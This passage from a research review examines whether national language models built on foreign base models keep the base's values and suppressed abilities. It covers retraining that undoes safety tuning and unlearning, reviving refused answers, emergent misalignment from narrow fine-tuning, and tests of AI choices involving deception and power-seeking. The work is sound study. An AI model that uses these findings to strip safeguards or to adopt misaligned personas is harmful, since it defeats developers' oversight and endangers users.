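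VentureBeat (2025) reported a deliberate reversal that went further, in which Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, made OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b act like a base model by training a very small share of its parameters. OpenAI had released only the tuned version. The altered model continued ordinary text instead of reasoning step by step, and gave answers that the original would have refused to give. Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to different texts, "with some error", but he doesn't claim to have recovered its weights.

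Without the real base model for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI could check how large that error was. A model trained on general text will also start to write like general text, whatever it learned before. Better evidence comes from a short test in which the altered model reproduced passages from three of six books, since it is unlikely to have learned them from such limited training. It kept some tuned habits, sometimes still behaving like a polite assistant when a prompt resembled a conversation.

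### Relearning after attempted removal

Machine unlearning is a harder test of the wrapper view than safety training, because it is meant to remove knowledge from a model, while safety training is usually meant to change what the model does with that knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used several unlearning methods on Yi-6B, a Chinese open-weight model, and on other models. They tried to remove a set of scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, then briefly retrained it and measured its accuracy on both that material and other material of the same kind that it was supposed to retain.

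| Removal method and later training | Removed material, before and after retraining | Retained material, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate; retrained on the removed material | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, learning rate six times higher; retrained on the removed material | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
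| Changes to selected weights; retrained on retained material | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
| Changes to selected weights; retrained on unrelated data | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

Gradient ascent reverses normal training, making the model worse at predicting the chosen text. At the low rate it seemed to ruin the model, but retraining restored almost everything. Some of the recovery on the removed material could be new learning, because the researchers retrained the model on it. The retained material is better evidence of what survived gradient ascent, because it was not in the retraining data. Accuracy on it still rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so the model must have kept most of the ability it needed. This may have been a general ability to predict abstracts and code rather than a memory of particular documents.

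At the higher learning rate, the model lost its abilities and did not regain them. Very high learning rates also did lasting damage to the counting models. Fine-tuning can evidently destroy what a model learned in pretraining, but here it destroyed nearly everything at once.

The last two rows come closest to what developers usually want, removing one thing and keeping the rest. In most of their experiments, Xu and colleagues could restore the model's performance by retraining it on as little as 10% of the removed material. When they changed only selected weights and retrained without any of the removed material, most of the lost performance did not return. They call this "seemingly irreversible", but even after retraining on unrelated data, the model scored 12 percentage points lower on the material it was meant to keep.

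### Whether unrelated data is enough

Retraining on some of the removed material and testing on the rest makes it easier to tell recovery from new learning, because the retraining data doesn't contain the test answers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used this design on Llama 3.2 3B. After retraining on 10% or 30% of the removed facts, the models recovered a substantial share of the others. Retraining on harmless data also brought knowledge back in most of the unlearned models.

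*Rethinking Benign Relearning* cites Deeb and Roger (2024), who tried to remove a model's knowledge of business and found that training on chemistry could bring it back. Chemistry questions can hardly teach business, so the knowledge must have survived. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this kind of recovery to sentence structure. Text structured like the removed text changes the weights in a similar direction, even if its subject is different.

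The effect varies a good deal with the training data. In *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning methods, all the harmless data had some effect, but the effect was larger for data that overlapped more with the removed material. Xu and colleagues likewise found that unrelated data worked more slowly than the removed material. In the last row of the table, unrelated data recovered less than 4 of the 51 points the model had lost.

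Some removal methods also withstand retraining much better than others. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. On the other three topics, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a related test, the score on removed facts rose to 58% with a rival method designed to prevent relearning. The low scores show that quick recovery is not inevitable, but they don't prove the facts were deleted, since a different kind of retraining might have recovered more.

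How the model acquired the knowledge may matter too. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that process both images and text forgot knowledge from pretraining more slowly than knowledge added by fine-tuning. Added knowledge should also be easier to remove because a perfect solution is known to exist. The model from before fine-tuning lacks that knowledge and has all the other abilities. For pretrained knowledge, there may be no such model close to the current one. Many unlearning studies first teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so their success may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

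### Models that never learned the material

The story-writing experiments included a control model that had never been exposed to the behaviour. Most unlearning studies instead judge recovery against the original model, which makes it harder to rule out that the retrained model quickly learned the behaviour afresh.

The right control also depends on what the developer wanted to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples from removing a behaviour. A model retrained without a few examples may still show the behaviour, because it can learn the behaviour from similar examples in the remaining data. Testing whether a behaviour is gone therefore requires a control model that never trained on any instance of it. For a foreign political slant, leaving a few hundred slanted articles out of the control's training data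 would not be enough.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment close to this control. The team removed text about biology that could be misused from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models were about as good as an unfiltered one at other subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models that had learned it and received safeguards after pretraining.

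The contrast was even clearer after training on harmless general text, which quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining but left the filtered models' knowledge of the subject unchanged. Because this text doesn't contain the suppressed facts, a model that recovers them after training on it must have kept them.

The filtered models could still use information about the subject when it was in their prompt, so filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to reason with it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. *DETER* shows that a model can also resist retraining for reasons other than ignorance. Active suppression during pretraining more than doubled resistance compared with unlearning after pretraining.

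These experiments concern factual knowledge on fairly well-defined subjects. A tendency such as a political slant may be spread across text on many subjects, which would make it harder to filter out of the data to build a control model trained without it. A model with no such slant might also pick one up from very few examples if it had already learned the facts and arguments involved. Fast recovery is therefore weaker evidence that a tendency was inherited from pretraining than that factual knowledge was.

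### Recovery in the laboratory and in normal use

If a suppressed ability returns much faster than a suitable control can learn it, most of what the model needs for that ability was still in its weights. This is weak evidence of how often users will see the ability, because chatting with a model doesn't normally change its weights. In all the experiments above, somebody trained the model again, in many cases on data chosen to bring the old behaviour back, and reversing DPO in GPT-2 required editing the weights. Neither elasticity nor the two forces described by Huang and colleagues act on a model that nobody is training.

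Prompting may fail to recover an ability that retraining can restore. When unlearning had caused a general but reversible collapse in their models, Xu and colleagues could not recover the lost material with adversarial prompts or five worked examples, but brief retraining restored it. Other suppressed abilities are much easier to recover by prompting. The counting model, for example, failed with one label but succeeded with two others. Developers therefore have to test separately whether prompting can recover an ability.

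The risk is greater for a model that developers keep updating. A national model may go through several rounds of training after its first release, and ministries or companies may adapt it further. Most of the data used in this later training will be unrelated to the behaviour that the first developer suppressed, but harmless data has weakened safeguards in several of these studies. The experiments on safety and factual knowledge did not test whether such data would also revive a foreign model's opinions or its silence on certain subjects.

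## Experiments on where values and biases come from

Retraining studies mostly test knowledge and safeguards, so they don't show where a model's opinions and biases come from. To find out, researchers have to vary the base model while keeping the later training fixed, and vice versa.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers fine-tune two base models on two datasets, one model and one dataset at a time, and test all four resulting models for the same tendency. Suppose they measure how often each model sides with a certain country in a dispute. The numbers in this table are invented.

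| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 70% | 60% |
| Base B | 30% | 20% |

On average, models built on base A take the country's side 65% of the time and models built on base B 25%, a difference of 40 points. The averages for the two datasets differ by only 10 points, so the tendency mostly follows the base. If base A's 60% and base B's 30% were swapped, the tendency would mostly follow the data.

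Averages can mislead when a tendency depends on combining a particular base model with a particular fine-tuning dataset. If two bases were each fine-tuned on two datasets, and base A with dataset 1 scored 70% while the other three combinations scored 20%, the average scores would differ by 25 points between bases and by 25 points between datasets, though neither base A nor dataset 1 raises the score alone. Comparing the datasets within each base reveals this, because the difference is 50 points for base A and zero for base B.

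Chance also affects the results, so researchers should train each combination of base model and fine-tuning dataset several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Even then, the results depend on which base models and datasets they chose. If two datasets express nearly the same opinions, the base model will seem decisive. The measured effect of the base model also includes every difference between the two base models, such as architecture and size, as well as pretraining text.

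### Cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, applied this design to 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. Their base models were OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and Google's T5-11B. They tuned each model separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They used low-rank adapters and three random seeds for each combination, and also tested the developers' own tuned versions of the two models.

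Each test compares the model's answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, for instance, one version asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the added material moved the model in the direction it usually moves people.

The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The average was 1.24 for models with the same dataset and 1.28 for models with different datasets. The base therefore mattered more, but it did not separate the models cleanly. On the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping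 by dataset scored 0.03.

The paper concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining. This fairly summarizes the overall pattern, but individual biases differ, as these averages over three seeds show.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

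Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and the framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently) clearly depend on the pretrained model. Loss aversion depends on the fine-tuning data, since it appears in both models after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 and in neither after fine-tuning on Flan.

Many of the scores are noisy. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, though they differed only in their random seed. The amount and method of tuning also affect the scores. Google's own Flan-T5, which had much more training on Flan, scored 0.44 on the framing effect, compared with 0.35 for the Allen Institute's tuned OLMo. The large gap between the bases in the table does not appear in the developers' own models.

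T5 also has a different architecture from OLMo, so the effect of the base model may not come from pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing six models that other groups had built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two base models that are much more alike. Grouping by base model again worked better than grouping by dataset, with a silhouette score of 0.10 compared with 0.01.

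Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on belief bias. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out. This would explain why the same dataset pushed the two models in opposite directions. But the untuned models scored only 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%, so their low bias scores may just mean that they could not answer questions in this format.

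### Values in reward models

Stronger evidence for inheritance comes from reward models, which score a chat model's replies during reinforcement learning. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on pairs of better and worse replies. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

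The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same settings and preference data. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Using a different preference dataset made little difference to the gap, but using more data reduced it. Mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and that amount did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

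These reward models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the difference could have come from Meta's and Google's tuning. However, Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the pretrained versions. One-word answers are a narrow test of values, but the result suggests an easily overlooked route for foreign influence. A country could write its own preference data and still end up with a reward model that partly reflects the foreign model it was built on.

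### When instruction and preference training set values

For opinions on political and social questions, the tuning data seems to matter more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models on two instruction datasets, WildChat (real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written instructions and answers), and tested them repeatedly during training. The 550 test questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

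Instruction training shifted the models' answers early and in the direction that the data leaned. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and this shift was nearly complete after 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Of the relevant examples that the researchers sampled, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's makers had set out to teach political values.

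Itzhak and colleagues measured something different, which may be why their findings look like the opposite of these. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on the topics tested here, and the two datasets' answers lean different ways. Tulu-2 and Flan were not designed to teach or remove loss aversion or framing effects, so they may not have differed much in ways that affect most of the 32 biases, or covered those biases enough to override the base model.

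Bhatia and colleagues trained their tuned models further on two popular preference datasets, using DPO and two other methods. They report that values changed minimally because the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets differ mostly in style and length and rarely in the opinion they express. But some of the changes were more than minimal. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27 and another by 0.20.

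To test the explanation, the researchers wrote preference data in which the two replies to each of 9,453 prompts took opposite sides. DPO now strongly amplified support for immigration in a model that already leaned that way, but it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when the data favoured that side. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, changed support by at most 0.02 in either direction, though it had more effect with a weaker penalty. A developer who wants to change a model's opinions through preference training therefore needs pairs that disagree about those opinions, and a method that doesn't hold the model too close to its starting point.

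Bhatia and colleagues did not vary pretraining, so their results can't show how much it contributed. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between the political stances in a model's training data and those in its answers. The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through later training. This evidence is only correlational, but it makes it unlikely that political opinions generally begin with instruction training.

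### National preferences

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach a different conclusion about favouritism between countries. They compared seven pairs of base and chat models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The models read about invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, then measured the log-odds of favouring China, where 0 is neutral and positive values favour China.

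The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, not significantly different from neutral. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven pairs, the chat model moved in the direction its maker's nationality would suggest. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The exception was 01.AI's Yi.

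With only seven companies, six out of seven could easily be chance (p = 0.125 on the paper's simplest test). Qwen was also the only model that clearly favoured China after tuning. When it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its preference was much weaker, with log-odds falling to 0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country. The multiple-choice score therefore overstates the preference a user would see when asking for a reasoned answer.

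A base model that scores as neutral may still have learned a preference in pretraining. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that tuning may have installed the bias or may have made their test sensitive to a bias already there. Methods that help base models answer could reduce this uncertainty. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) put human survey answers in the prompt as examples, which made the results more stable. They still found that instruction tuning can reverse the direction of a political bias.

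A more basic problem with inferring a preference's origin from pairs like these is that each company tuned its own base model on its own data, so both differ between the models. Belief bias in OLMo and T5 also appeared only after tuning, yet its direction depended on the base model. Separating the effects of base model and data for Qwen would require tuning its base model on Meta's data and Meta's base model on Alibaba's. Companies rarely release all of this data, so outsiders can't run that experiment in full.

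### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct test of pretraining is to change the text and train new models from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using four 6.9-billion-parameter models to find out whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI removed. They trained the other two on data with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

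Each dilemma in the test had two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or otherwise work against its developers' aims. One set of questions was drawn from articles and the other from textbooks. The added documents covered situations like those in the article questions. The researchers kept the textbook questions out of the documents to see whether the effect would generalise.

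| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same instruction training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that a disposition from pretraining can survive a lot of later training.

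The effect of the negative documents did not last in the same way, and after tuning, the model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. So an unwanted tendency in the pretraining text won't necessarily reappear in the finished model, and its effect may not even be in the same direction.

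However, the safety examples in the later training dealt mostly with toxic language and requests for dangerous help, not with these dilemmas. Training on deception or the pursuit of power might have weakened the positive effect more. The researchers also had the resources for only one run of each model, and two-option questions are a simple measure of behaviour.

Developers can use this method without pretraining a model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the positive documents only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, the tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout pretraining. If other dispositions work the same way, developers could use continued pretraining to give a base model from another country local values as well as the local language.

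### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments so far, training mostly changed behaviour on topics related to its data. Betley and colleagues (2025) found an exception, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, the models gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later work that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. A low-rank adapter of rank one, the smallest possible, was enough to produce it. Such models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so their safety training has not simply disappeared.

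One reading is that fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions deeply. A small amount of data on a narrow subject altered how the models discussed power, harm and society, which looks like much more than a wrapper around one behaviour. The other reading is that the model learned many characters from its pretraining text, including villains and cheats, and fine-tuning only made the assistant more likely to behave like one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a more general idea from Marks and colleagues (2026), that the ordinary helpful assistant is also a character, which training selects from the base model and then refines.

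Much of the internal evidence favours selection. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that was especially effective at controlling misalignment. Strengthening it made models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The misalignment also occurred in models that had never had safety training, so it can't just be the loss of a safeguard. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse it.

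*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. The researchers also searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. This fits the idea of inherited characters, but the search shows only which documents match the features. Testing whether the features come from such stories would require pretraining a model without them.

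A feature that researchers find in a misaligned model might have come from the fine-tuning. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful training and compares them with random directions as a control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before the narrow training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

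Selection may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to answer questionnaires as each character would have before the fine-tuning. If the assistant still turned harmful, selection alone would be enough to explain the change.

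The two readings may be compatible, since a slight change to the weights could be enough to select another character and so alter the model's behavior on almost every subject. The selection account implies that the unwanted characters stay available. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding stories of well-behaved AI to pretraining but failed, perhaps because the villains remained in the rest of the text.

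### Dispositions compared with capabilities

Fine-tuning can change some dispositions much faster than it can teach a missing capability, because the model can already give answers that express either disposition. The 3-billion-parameter Llama made nearly all of its shift to neutrality on immigration in the first 9% of its instruction training. In the data-filtering experiments, by contrast, 10,000 steps of training did not make up for biology that a model had never learned.

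This advantage shrinks when a disposition is expressed indirectly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction-tuned models often express less open social bias, though implicit bias may remain. In one study it cites, models showed little open prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but substantial prejudice when the person's dialect implied it, particularly after training on human feedback. Developers probably write most of their corrective examples for the obvious form of a question, so the base model may still shape answers to the less obvious forms.

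The values that a national developer adds to a foreign base model may be as easy to undo as emergent misalignment was. The developer would need to retest them after each later round of training, with indirect questions as well as direct ones.

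## How much training national models add to a foreign base

Most of the experiments so far used short training runs. National developers often train for much longer, on text in languages that were scarce in the foreign base's pretraining data, so results from light fine-tuning may not carry over to their models. Some developers train a foreign base on hundreds of billions of additional tokens, while others use fewer than one billion.

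### How developers built their models

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained its first SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages from scratch and has since built on models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version. The team continued pretraining Google's Gemma 2 9B and the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens (55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code). They then ran two rounds of instruction tuning on 16.8 million pairs of requests and replies. Google's and Alibaba's chat models had written 5 million of these pairs, so the new data also brought in foreign influence. At several points the team merged models by combining the weights of separately trained versions without further training.

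Token counts differ widely even within the SEA-LION family. For the fourth version, *OpenSeal* (2026) gives about 500 billion tokens for the model built on Gemma and 100 billion for the one built on Qwen. Version 4.8, released in September 2026, is built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore trained the 30-billion-parameter model on another 150 billion tokens and the 120-billion-parameter model on 33.5 billion. The smaller model started from a base checkpoint, but the report is inconsistent about where the larger one started. The text names a checkpoint that NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), lists as post-trained, while the SEA-LION report's table of settings names the base version.

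The later tuning of version 4.8 also relied on NVIDIA. AI Singapore used on-policy distillation, in which the model in training generates a reply and a stronger "teacher" model provides its own prediction for each token. The teacher was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. AI Singapore then merged each of its two models with one that NVIDIA had tuned.

Indonesia's Sahabat-AI was built in more stages. The technology company GoTo and the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison started the project with support from AI Singapore. GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1* reports training the base version of SEA-LION v3 on another 50 billion tokens. AI Singapore's *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3* traces that model to the base version of Gemma 2. The Llama 3 version, described in GoTo's *Llama3 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*, started from an instruction-tuned SEA-LION model instead. Continued pretraining of the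 9-billion-parameter model took seven days on 32 GPUs. The later tuning took six hours on eight GPUs, according to a third-party summary, PromptLayer's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 Instruct*.

*Sarvam-M*, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, lists no continued pretraining, only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a model from the French company Mistral. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025) identifies that model as the base version of Mistral Small 3.1. The developers selected 3.7 million prompts and converted about a third into ten Indian languages. They generated many of the replies with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and found that some had a political slant. For example, a question about the 2010 US midterm elections produced a reply about China's principle of non-interference. Using Llama 3.3 70B to look for such bias, they flagged about 0.5% of the examples and regenerated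 the replies, partly with a debiased model from the US company Perplexity. They also rewrote about 5% of replies to suit an Indian context.

The lightest case is a British project described in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*. Drayson (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter on Nemotron 3 Super to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British norms and its use of a computer terminal. The nine datasets total 712 million tokens, of which 84% are records of terminal use and only about 6% come from the Welsh material. Training may have used fewer tokens, because its sequences were 2,048 tokens long and the terminal records average nearly 20,000.

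| Model | Starting checkpoint | Continued pretraining | Later tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 8B (Singapore) | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 200 billion tokens | Instruction and preference training, merging |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B (Singapore) | Nemotron 3 Super, base or chat unclear | 33.5 billion tokens | Instruction training, distillation, merging |
| Sahabat-AI 9B (Indonesia) | SEA-LION v3 9B, base | 50 billion tokens, after Singapore's 200 billion | About 771,000 instruction pairs, then alignment |
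| Sarvam-M 24B (India) | Mistral Small 3.1, base | None listed | Instruction training, reinforcement learning |
| Jupiter-N 120B (UK) | Nemotron 3 Super, chat | None | Adapter trained on up to 0.7 billion tokens |

Japan has both models built on foreign ones and models trained from scratch. The Institute of Science Tokyo (2026) and a national research institute made GPT-OSS Swallow from OpenAI's gpt-oss by continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Institute of Science Tokyo used similar stages to make Qwen3 Swallow. Neither gpt-oss nor Qwen3 32B has a released base version, so the Swallow models built on them had to start from tuned checkpoints. The National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-4 from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, as it announced in *Release of New Japanese LLMs*.

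### Why the token ratio is only a rough guide

NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Super on a corpus of 25 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added 33.5 billion. The ratio is

33.5 billion / 25 trillion = 0.00134,

or about 0.13%, which is one new token for every 746 old ones. For SEA-LION v3 8B the ratio is about 1.3%, using the 15.6 trillion tokens that Lu and colleagues list for Llama 3. For Jupiter-N it is below 0.003%.

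These percentages understate the local contribution, because most of the original tokens were in other languages. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates that Southeast Asian languages made up less than 0.5% of Llama 2's training data. If the same was true of Llama 3, it was trained on at most 78 billion Southeast Asian tokens. SEA-LION v3 added 110 billion, so local training may have more than doubled the text the model had seen in those languages. The most recent training data also has more influence than its share of the total suggests (see the discussion of elasticity).

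The amount of text in a token also varies. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and found that it produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. A billion tokens of Tamil therefore contain about as much text as 200 million did with the earlier tokenizer.

The number of updates and the learning rate are a better guide to how far training can move the weights. Each update in the SEA-LION v4.8 runs covered 1,024 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, so the larger model had about 4,000 updates and the smaller one about 17,900. At their maximum learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00003, a weight that moved in the same direction with every update would change by roughly 0.04 in the larger model and 0.54 in the smaller. The same calculation gave 0.0015 for DPO in GPT-2. Real weights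 move back and forth, so these are rough upper limits, but they show that continued pretraining can change a model far more than the preference training in the toxicity studies could.

Even this measure does not predict how much a model's performance will change. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 46.9 to 51.6. The 120-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 63.4, with less than a quarter of the new tokens and a lower learning rate. Its size probably helped, and it had more steps of later tuning.

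### What continued pretraining replaces

Continued pretraining can weaken what the foreign developer taught a model. Jindal and colleagues found this after training a Llama chat model on at most a billion tokens of news, and Ng and colleagues found it with 200 billion tokens. The original Llama chat model scored 77.0 on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey checkable instructions such as a word limit. Their figures imply a score of about 59 after continued pretraining.

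The score recovered slowly. A round of instruction tuning on about 9.5 million pairs raised it only to 62.9, and a second round, on 7.3 million pairs, raised it to 78.8. Slow recovery would normally count against the wrapper view, but the first round consisted mostly of mathematics, code and reasoning, which may have done little to exercise the ability to follow such instructions. Jindal and colleagues also restored this ability without retraining, by adding back a weight difference, so at least some of what the model needs for it can survive further training.

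The same model's Tamil scores suggest another conflict between old and new skills. The score rose from 15.4 in the original chat model to 46.6 after instruction tuning and a first merge. The team then merged in the original Llama chat model and two related ones to make replies more helpful. The Tamil score fell to 35.4, while the score for following instructions in Thai rose from 67 to 78.

After preference training, the Tamil score had fallen to 26.4. A final merge of three models, which had scored 15.4, 35.4 and 26.4, raised it to 43.6. Merging uses no new text, so the weights must already have contained most of what the model needed for the higher score. The drop in Tamil therefore looks more like suppression than deletion, even after very heavy training.

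Developers try to limit forgetting by mixing in material similar to the original training data. Ng and colleagues say that including 25% English text kept their models competitive with the original base models in English. That is plausible, but comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the English text. Sahabat-AI's results suggest that such mixing is not always enough.

| Test language | Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 9B | Sahabat-AI 9B |
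|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 58.6 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Javanese | 63.8 | 63.4 | 69.9 |
| Sundanese | 54.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| English | 13.3 | 22.0 | 19.6 |

A language's share of Sahabat-AI's new training data was a poor guide to whether the model got better at it. Indonesian made up 55% of the data and English about 28%, yet the model scored lower in both than the SEA-LION model it started from. Javanese and Sundanese made up only 3% each, but the model's scores in them rose by more than five points. Some of these differences may be noise, since GoTo tested the non-English languages on samples of 100 to 1,000 questions per dataset.

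SEA-LION v4.8's Burmese results are the best evidence that training added a new ability. The scores below subtract what a model could get by guessing, so zero means no better than chance.

| Burmese test | 30B, NVIDIA | 30B, SEA-LION | 120B, NVIDIA | 120B, SEA-LION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 15.5 | 53.1 | 18.0 | 61.7 |
| General knowledge | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| Culture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 |

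The smaller model learned to follow instructions in Burmese, but only the larger one also learned to answer questions about general knowledge and culture. Training may still have taught the larger model few new facts. NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model already scored 75.7 on general knowledge in Indonesian, so much of the gain in Burmese could come from using existing knowledge in a new language. The culture score is harder to explain that way. Both scores also include the effects of distillation and merging, so they don't isolate what continued pretraining contributed.

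Some abilities got worse. The smaller SEA-LION model scored 53.3 on general knowledge in Malay, while the two NVIDIA models of the same size scored 61.6 and 71.2, even though Malay was one of the five languages with the most weight in SEA-LION's training data.

Benchmark scores can't show whether training rewrote the parts of a network that handle a language. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing language-specific neurons, which fire mainly on text in one language, in the foreign base and its derivative. If the same neurons handled Burmese in both models, with nearly unchanged value vectors, training would mostly have changed when they fire. If their value vectors had changed a lot, or if different neurons handled Burmese in the derivative, the wrapper description would not fit. Researchers would need to measure how strongly the neurons fire as well as their weights, as with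 the toxic neurons in GPT-2.

### Between a light adapter and continued pretraining

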